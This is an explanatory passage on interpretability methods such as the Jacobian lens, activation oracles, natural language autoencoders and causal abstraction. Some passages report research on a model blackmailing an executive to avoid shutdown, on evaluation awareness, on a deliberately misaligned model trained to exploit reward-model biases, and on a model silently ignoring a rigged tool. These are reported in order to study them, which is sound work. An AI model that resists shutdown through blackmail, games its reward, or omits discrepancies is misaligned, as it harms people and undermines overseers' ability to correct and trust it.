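A language model produces its next token by multiplying the final residual stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier layer. If h is the residual stream at that layer, the readout is

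softmax(W_U norm(h)),

where "norm" rescales the activation and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the model's prediction if all the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), an introduction to these methods, applied the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", which requires the model to identify the animal before describing it. At layer 15 and for some layers above it, the top tokens were generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

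The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers because it assumes that every layer uses the same directions as the last one. If an early layer stores "spider" along a different direction, the final matrix will decode it as something else. This is another case of the rotation problem, with a separate rotation at each layer.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this with a Jacobian, the kind of matrix that Sussillo and Barak used to study recurrent networks near fixed points. Here it describes how a small change at one layer affects the last layer. The method has four steps:

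1. Choose a layer ℓ and a position t in a text. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in the activation there would change each number in the final residual stream, both at t and at every later position t′.
2. Average the resulting matrices over positions and over a thousand texts, which gives one matrix per layer, J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].
3. To read an activation h from that layer, multiply it by J_ℓ and then decode it as before, with softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).
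4. List the tokens with the highest scores.

If J_ℓ left every activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens. In any one text, an activation may promote "eight" only because the sentence asks about legs. Averaging over many unrelated texts mostly cancels out such effects, leaving the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to use, now or later. On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top concept at layers 22–24, before the logit lens showed any sign of it.

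A third method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's eventual output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to decode the model's eventual answer rather than what the activation currently represents. It learns whatever correlates with the output, so it may produce "eight" for an activation that represents a spider.

### Testing the readout

The Jacobian lens assigns each token a direction at every layer, so researchers can edit a concept as well as read it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

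Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that combinations of so few directions can express. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, so they tested whether it affects the model's answers. They built a direction for each middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically made up 10–15% of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder worked on 28%, and on only 6% when they held the J-space part fixed.

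They also removed the ten most active lens directions at every position, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any token the model was about to output, because removing those might only have stopped it from writing its answer. Removing directions across the widest band reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance was almost unchanged on classifying sentiment, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions, but on translation, summaries and analogies it fell well below that of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps. This suggests that the J-space holds intermediate results that the model would otherwise write in its chain of thought, which makes the lens a promising tool for reading unwritten reasoning.

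### What the lens can miss

The lens can show only concepts that have a single token. When Claude recognises a prompt injection, an attempt to plant instructions in material it reads, "prompt" and "injection" appear separately, and the interpreter has to connect them. The list also doesn't show how its concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a correct thought about spiders or to several unrelated thoughts. In about the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise, either because nothing is ready to be put into words or because a linear approximation fails across that many layers. Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense to the researchers.

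Most of the model's features also lie outside the J-space, including some it relies on. Claude tracks a line's length to break the line in the right place. While it was continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and altering the number directions didn't move the line break. When Claude was asked for the length, the number appeared in the J-space, and the same alteration changed its answer. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might likewise not appear in the lens if training had made it automatic.

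A word that appears in the lens may also have no role in the current task. "Spanish" appeared whenever Claude read a Spanish passage. After the researchers swapped it for "French", Claude named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda thinks there is overwhelming evidence for some shared store of intermediate results, but expects the lens to produce many false positives and considers it better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

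Nanda also questioned an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 could try to prevent its shutdown by blackmailing an executive. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as the model read the prompt. Removing the directions for those words reduced the share of responses that called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. But the edit also makes the model less likely to write such words, and writing "this is a test" may itself change what the model does next. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of an unspoken suspicion.

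Nanda's group tried to repeat several of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The group reproduced the results on translation between languages but not those on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because it made mistakes or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have related directions, so swapping one partly swaps the other. Gurnee and colleagues had checked for this in Claude, where swaps of the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, as expected if the model computes the answer from the middle step.

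Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, object to using tokens as a stand-in for concepts. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" are separate tokens, while "sheepdog" may have no token of its own. If the lens misses some concepts for this reason, the estimate of 25 active directions could be too low as a count of concepts. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest that it could be too high, since several tokens may describe one idea. Butlin's group also points out that the lens selects directions with large effects on the output, which makes it less surprising that other parts of the network respond strongly to them.

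The choice of vocabulary can determine which concepts an interpreter discovers. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean", and Nanda's group found these tokens in the lens's output when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Weakening the corresponding representations made the model miss more of the puns. Claude may have a similar state, but the lens cannot label it without a single token that expresses it.

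### Asking a second model

Activation oracles avoid the one-word limit. An oracle is a copy of the model under study, trained to answer ordinary questions about an activation, which it receives in place of a word in its prompt. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that oracles can answer questions very different from those in their training, and can describe knowledge that later training has added to a model. Researchers can ask an oracle almost any question. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment". They asked with the options in both orders and averaged the results, since the order can affect the answer.

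Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and these usually come from the text that produced the activation. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), for example, devotes 37.5% of its training data to information about the user and another 37.5% to predicting the surrounding text. The oracle has to generalise from these cases to questions about what the model believes or intends.

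*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, and cites a test in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep only those that mostly agree. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which an oracle fails to put into words a concept that the activation contains. A question can also suggest its own answer, so an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian may produce a plausible "yes" without using any information from the activation.

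### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Like a sparse autoencoder, their method compresses an activation and tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of text. It uses two models:

1. The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. It receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
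2. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's layers up to the one that h came from. It receives only the description, and a final linear step turns its last activation into a guess at h.
3. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared error, ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is r² applied to whole activations.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, since it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, many truncated texts and asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each text stopped. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this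 training, the reconstructions typically explained 0.3–0.4 of the variance in the activations. At this stage the verbalizer is learning to imitate Claude's guesses about a text, which nobody has checked against the internal state of the model being interpreted.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each, and the verbalizer earns more reward when the error is smaller. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial style. The finished translators explained 0.6–0.8 of the variance in the activations.

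The reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their scores rose. To check the finished translators for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the exact wording carries little hidden information. These tests don't show that the descriptions are true, because a consistently wrong description would pass them just as well.

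### A rhyme and a Russian reply

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended with "grab it". The description of the activation at the line break, before the model had begun the second line, repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the second line then ended with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other attempts produced odd text, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

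Adding "mouse" to the description might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoided this problem because its edit contained no numbers. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

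The method was more useful when it suggested a question nobody had thought to ask. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to a Russian speaker long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the language of the eventual reply and rarely to other foreign languages.

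The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to guess a user's "real" language from faint hints. The researchers searched the data and found such examples. This is unusually good evidence because translating the activations into words led to a prediction about something outside the model that people could check directly.

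Translations also helped automated investigators identify the motive of a deliberately misaligned version of Haiku 3.5, which its developers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. The investigators could do this without seeing the training data, while a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. Some descriptions named the fictitious Oxford study from which the model had learned about the biases. However, the verbalizer was a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have supplied the name from its own memory when the activation contained only a hint.

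### Invented details

The descriptions often contain what the researchers call confabulations, which are false statements about the text. For example, the translator described a passage about Korean history as citing the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real historical record that the passage didn't name. Like most of these errors, this one was related to the text's subject. About 64% of the Opus 4.6 translator's claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about finer details.

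Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to show whether an individual claim was true. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout reinforcement learning, even as the translators improved on tests such as inferring a user's occupation.

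All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. They provide only indirect evidence about claims such as "the model suspects a test". Deciding whether to trust a translator is harder when nobody knows the answer.

### Starting from false descriptions

Other researchers tested how much the translations depend on Claude's initial guesses. They trained translators for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the summaries used in the warm start. First they ended every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence from all descriptions in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. When they instead spread praise of Carthage throughout the summaries, it remained in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. The 150-token limit on descriptions created pressure to drop anything that didn't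 help with reconstruction.

Next they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. When summarizing an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. One translator learned from these false summaries and a second from truthful ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the translators' claims with 1,000 new texts and judged how many of the claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

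| | Truthful start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false start barely changed the final reconstruction score, but the translator ended up making less than a tenth as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning also made the normal translator less truthful, although its reconstructions improved.

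Suppose a verbalizer writes "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat. The reconstructor, which learns from the same descriptions, would soon rebuild a dog's activation from the word "cat". The reconstruction score could be perfect even though every description was wrong, because reconstruction requires only that the two models use the same code. Andreas and colleagues compared messages by what they imply about a shared world, and this pair of models would fail that test.

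Something like this may have happened in the experiment, if the false claims varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn. The researchers also suggest a simpler explanation. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the part of a description about the last word matters most for reconstruction. A translator trained on only that part of each truthful summary reached 0.67, so a translator could score about 0.7 while getting little right beyond the last word.

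The researchers caution that they tested only one model, which was fairly small and old, and used 20,000 documents instead of the 100,000 in the original training recipe for Qwen. Even their normal translators made far fewer plausible claims than the one for Opus 4.6, so the problem may be less severe in larger models. But the Opus translator explained less of the variance (0.61) than theirs did, which is another reason not to treat the reconstruction score as a measure of truth, although the comparison is between different models. They also judged claims against the text rather than the model's computation. A model processing a passage about textiles might conceivably be representing Portugal, but this can't plausibly explain a failure rate above 99%.

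### Using a translation in practice

It makes sense to look for themes that recur in the descriptions of many tokens and to give little weight to names, quotations and numbers. An interpreter can check claims about the text against the text itself. An interpreter who trains a translator should report both the reconstruction score and how many of the checkable claims in its descriptions are true.

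A theme's absence from the descriptions is weak evidence that the model isn't representing it. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet the descriptions of activations right next to those words didn't mention suspicion. The layer also matters. For the misaligned Haiku model, a translator trained on activations from just before the middle of the network revealed the motive, while one trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through revealed only some of the resulting behaviours.

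An interpreter might scan a whole conversation with the Jacobian lens first, because it takes less compute, then use a natural language autoencoder to translate the few positions where something unexpected appears. The lens needs one matrix per layer, and Nanda reports that ten short texts are enough to compute a fairly good one. Training an autoencoder for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 took a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 high-end processors, and the trained autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for each activation.

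Any important conclusion then needs support from another method. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and ignored the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed this by tracing which sparse-autoencoder features contributed to the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. Agreement between a lens and a language autoencoder would have been less convincing, because the two may make some of the same mistakes. Nanda expects both to depend on how the model represents its vocabulary.

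## Finding concepts that have no name and teaching them to people

Lenses and language autoencoders describe activations in existing words, which helps little when a concept has no name. An interpreter can instead teach the concept through examples, or give it a new word and ask a model to explain that word.

### Looking for chess concepts that nobody has listed

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) used examples. McGrath and colleagues had already used probes to find many human concepts in AlphaZero, but Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that no one had listed. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task, and assumed each corresponds to a direction in the activations. They wanted concepts that motivate plans, so they compared sequences of moves instead of single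 positions.

AlphaZero's search explores many possible continuations, or lines, from a position and estimates how good each one is. The method uses these estimates in place of human labels:

1. Choose a position from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves. (A gap of 75 points means that the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker.) Such positions probably involve something that AlphaZero learned late in training.
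2. Take the line that AlphaZero's search prefers and a clearly worse one.
3. Run the network on the positions along both lines. Call its activations at one layer zₜ⁺ for the preferred line and zₜ⁻ for the worse one, where t is the number of moves played.
4. Find the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values for which v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step. If the plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, reverse the inequality.
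5. Add more inequalities from worse lines that branch off later, so that fewer vectors fit by accident.

This is a convex optimisation problem, which means that a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on a merely good one. Minimising the sum of absolute values favours sparse vectors, much like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder. Suppose a layer has two units, and the preferred line's activations exceed the worse line's by (2, 1) at one step and by (1, −0.5) at another. If the preferred line has to score at least 1 point higher each time, the cheapest vector is (1, 0). It ignores unit 2, which is higher in the preferred line at one step and lower at the other. (Without some minimum difference, a vector of zeros would satisfy every inequality.)

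In both of the late layers that Schut and colleagues searched, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned more independent directions than positions from grandmasters' games (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer, and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other). The raw board inputs showed almost no difference, so the gap isn't simply due to a wider variety of positions in AlphaZero's games.

### Filtering the candidates

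Many of the vectors this method finds represent familiar concepts or fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could help another network. They first collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector favours AlphaZero's preferred line over a worse one at every step. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes, trained it to imitate the finished program on some of them, and tested it on the rest.

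The students learned much more from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they played the concept's positions as well as versions of AlphaZero trained for 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Training on prototypes also improved their play in random test positions more than training on random positions did, so part of what they learned was probably general chess skill. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

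To filter for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in the activations for human games, and then from those for AlphaZero's games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters.

A vector can pass the novelty filter even if people already know the concept. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so we should expect AlphaZero's directions to have some advantage. Grandmasters may also know an idea that rarely appears in their games, for example because their opponents avoid the positions where it works.

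### Four grandmasters

One of the surviving concepts shows how hard these plans are to put into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural bishop move to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice near White's own king.

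Chess players know the individual ideas, but Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear what the two plans have in common. They roughly describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and defensive goals. They also fitted a graph of relationships between concepts, which connected this one to known concepts such as "space" and "recapture".

To test whether people could learn such concepts, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters who were current or former world champions. The players first tried to solve one set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to that set, then tried a new set. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each set. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

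| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the evidence is less conclusive than the paper's statistics suggest. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But scores change by whole puzzles, and with eight rises and two falls the standard error can't be much below 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero.

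A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. The main paper describes no players who solved both sets without seeing any solutions, or who studied random AlphaZero positions in between, although it does compare the network students with others trained on random positions. The grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for non-obvious ideas. They assigned puzzles to the two sets at random, but with so few puzzles, one set could easily have been harder by chance. They present the study as a proof of concept.

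I think the AlphaZero study provides reasonable evidence that the network represents concepts that the best human players don't know but can learn. The players missed three-quarters of the first puzzles, and one called AlphaZero's moves "something new". But the study can't establish how much of what AlphaZero has learned people could learn too, because the researchers selected concepts that another network could learn. They also looked only for sparse, linear vectors, and for one concept per plan, so they could have missed a concept that the network represents as a curve, like the circle of weekdays in language models. The method also needs a search procedure that ranks alternatives, which most language models don't have.

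### Giving a concept a new word

The grandmasters could learn a concept without a name, but a name would make it easier to discuss. In their earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argued that a useful new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey precise information. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed a way to teach such words to a language model and have the model explain them:

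1. Collect questions with two answers each, one that shows the concept and one ordinary answer.
2. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Start the new token with the embedding of an unrelated word.
3. Add "Give me a … answer" to each question, with the new word in the gap. Adjust only the new embedding, so that the answers showing the concept become more likely and the ordinary ones less likely. The rest of the model stays the same.
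4. Ask the model for synonyms of the new word, or for a longer description of what it means.
5. Put a synonym or description into the prompt in place of the new word, and measure whether the model's answers change in the same way. The paper calls this plug-in evaluation.

In an early experiment, the researchers trained a word for single-sentence answers in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. When asked for synonyms, the model included "lack". Although this seemed like a mistake, asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the 1.2 sentences of the training examples. The model's recipe for tiramisu was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, where the median response fell from 37 sentences to 4.

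Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that affects models much as the new word does but seems to people to be unrelated to it. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, explicitly asking Gemma for a single sentence doesn't give its answers the terse tone that "lack" does. In this respect, "lack" describes the new word better than the researchers' own label did.

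They then tested seven concepts more systematically. In the table, 0% means the model's answers were no different from usual, and 100% means they showed the concept as strongly as the training examples did.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
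| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The researchers put 12 questions about each word to Gemma, and a stronger model summarised the replies to produce the long descriptions. These often worked about as well as the words, although Gemma had not been trained on any description of the concepts. But the summariser may not always have relied on the content of Gemma's replies about a word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that, for the "like" concept, it may have drawn on the unusually frequent use of "like" in those replies.

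The synonyms are harder to interpret. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of the one for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for the trained word were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". These may reflect the starting point more than anything added by training. Asking for an "accurate" answer also scored 27%. It therefore makes sense to try the starting word and some random words in the same prompt before treating a strange synonym as a discovery.

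The researchers chose these seven concepts and could already describe them. They also tried a concept that is much harder for people to judge, which was whether an answer is more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model. With a new word for this concept, Gemma's answers met the criterion 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. New words can therefore control a property that people can't easily recognise. The experiment tested only this control, not whether Gemma could explain the word. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* adds that nobody has yet worked out when models can describe what they have learned in this way.

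Plug-in evaluation tests whether a model responds to a description as intended, but not whether a person would understand the description. "Lack" did well on the test but would mislead anyone who took it as an explanation. The reconstruction score of a language autoencoder has a similar weakness.

### A quiz for the person

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose testing the person's understanding directly. In agentic interpretability, a language model teaches someone about itself through conversation, keeping track of what that person already knows. Kim and colleagues treat a machine concept as a function f(x, y) = c, which assigns a value c to each pair of input x and output y. The concept might be familiar, such as whether the model would refuse a request, or foreign, such as whether "neuron 1383 fires". The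 person has learned it if they can predict its value on new cases, even if they can't name it.

In the AlphaZero study, the grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's move, which a strong player can sometimes do without having learned the concept. A useful addition would have been a quiz that showed them 20 new positions and asked which ones were prototypes, with the vector's inequalities determining the correct answers. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Half of the positions should be prototypes, because if prototypes were rare, a player could score well by always saying "no". The other half should look similar to the prototypes, so that players can't pass by noticing something superficial, such as how many pieces are left.

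Agentic interpretability is still mostly a proposal, and Kim and colleagues' examples are hypothetical. It depends on the model's cooperation. A deceptive model could leave out what the person needs to know, so Kim and colleagues recommend inspecting its internals directly when the stakes are high. Even a cooperative model may not know why it behaves as it does. Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as substitute learners while developing a method. The "lack" result is a reason for caution, because a substitute might learn from an explanation that no person could use.

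When nobody can calculate a concept's true value, a quiz has no correct answers to check against, so Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether the person gets better at a task, such as winning at chess. In science, an experimenter can also check whether an idea from a model works in the system it describes. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, give an example from the control of turbulent flow. An attribution method, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to a network's output, identified the most important structures in the flow. Researchers then used these structures to design the reward for a learning agent, which found a very effective way to control the flow. This suggests the attribution method had found something physically important. But it scored regions of the flow rather than a feature inside the network, and an agent can exploit such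 structures without any person learning a new concept.

### Searching for distinctions that stay unnamed

Some internal structures may resist both description and teaching. Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for finding candidates:

- Researchers can reliably locate the structure across a defined range of contexts.
- Changing it has a reproducible effect on the model's computation or behaviour.
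- Attempts to describe it in human terms give weak or inconsistent results, even though the structure itself stays stable.

Researchers would look for candidate concepts and their possible effects in one set of data, then test them on another set without changing the procedure. Otherwise, some combinations might seem to work by chance because researchers tried so many. They would also compare the effect of each change with the effects of changes of the same size in random directions. The effect can be odd, such as making it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a", as long as researchers can measure it consistently.

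A structure with an odd effect can still be describable. For example, anyone can understand a rule about the letter "a". A better candidate for an unnamed concept would be a set of internal states that look unrelated to us but can replace one another in the model with little effect on what follows. Researchers could establish this by experiment without knowing what the states have in common. Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples and don't report any confirmed unnamed distinctions.

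The third criterion is the hardest to apply, because a failure to describe something may only mean that the tools are weak. Consider unit 1 of the key-and-door agent, which holds (k − d)/√2. It looks like a detector for the key in levels where the door is always shut, and like a detector for a shut door in levels where the agent always has the key. The unit is easy to locate, changing it could reliably affect the agent's behaviour, and its description depends on which levels the interpreter examines. It could therefore meet all three criteria, even though the agent represents only familiar concepts, a key and a door.

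Before calling a distinction unnamed, researchers should try other axes, more varied examples and several independent ways of describing it, and they should try to teach it to people. AlphaZero's concepts were hard to describe, but grandmasters seem to have learned at least some of them from examples. If people can pass a quiz on a distinction, they can learn it, and it may only lack a name. Failure is harder to interpret, because people might still learn the distinction from a better teacher or more examples.

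## Testing an explanation by changing the model's internal state

If an activation means what an interpreter thinks it means, changing it should change the agent's behaviour in a predictable way. Researchers can test this directly because they can overwrite any number in a network while it runs. These edits provided the best evidence that the Sokoban agent uses its plans. But interventions can mislead as easily as probes can, especially when nobody knows what the activation should mean.

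### Ways to intervene

Four kinds of intervention are common, and they support different conclusions:

- In ablation, the researcher removes part of an activation, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. If performance falls, the network probably needed that part.
- In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the activation. If the behaviour changes as intended, the direction is enough to produce the change, whether or not the network normally uses it that way. Editing a language autoencoder's description of an activation is an indirect form of steering.
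- In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies part of an activation from one run into the other. If the output changes, that part carries some of the difference between the inputs.
- An interchange intervention is a patch with a precise prediction. The interpreter has a hypothesis about what the copied part represents, and works out from it what the new output should be.

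A researcher can ablate or steer along a direction without a hypothesis about what it represents. An interchange intervention needs a complete hypothesis about one step of the computation, so the hypothesis can fail in more ways.

### Moving a sum from one run to another

Suppose a network adds three numbers. An interpreter thinks it computes (a + b) + c and stores the inner sum, a + b, along some direction in a middle layer. The test goes like this:

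1. Run the network on a base input, 1, 2, 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, 4, 5, 6, and record the value along the chosen direction. If the hypothesis is right, this value represents 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the value along that direction with the recorded one.
4. Compare the output with the prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

If the direction has no effect, the output stays at 6. If it carries everything about the input, the output becomes 15. An output of 12 fits a network that computes the inner sum a + b, but it also fits one that computes a + (b + c), because the source's b + c is 5 + 6 = 11, and 1 + 11 is also 12. A source of 4, 5, 7 would distinguish the two, since the first network would then output 12 and the second 13.

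Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of predictions that hold, so a network that matches 930 of 1,000 predictions scores 0.93. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that this equals ordinary accuracy if the base and source are always the same input. The score also needs a baseline, because in a yes-or-no task where the predicted answer changes for only half of the pairs, an intervention that does nothing scores 0.5.

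The researcher also has to patch along the right direction. In the key-and-door agent, the two units hold (0, 1.41) in a base run with the key and an open door, and (0, 0) in a source run with neither. Copying unit 1 from the source run into the base run changes nothing, and copying unit 2 erases both facts. To remove only the key, the researcher has to swap in the source run's value along the key direction, (0.71, 0.71). This produces (−0.71, 0.71), the state for an open door and no key.

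Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. Researchers keep the network's weights fixed and train a rotation of its activations so that as many interchange predictions as possible are correct.

### Causal abstraction

The general theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The definition needs a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's states, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers,

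τ(the network's state after i) = the algorithm's state after ω(i).

Under this equation, intervening on the network and then translating with τ must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. Conjugacy between two networks' dynamics has a similar form, but here τ can ignore details of the network, and the equation also covers interventions.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. The researchers could not match the two intermediate comparisons to separate sets of neurons in the trained network, but they could after rotating a hidden layer.

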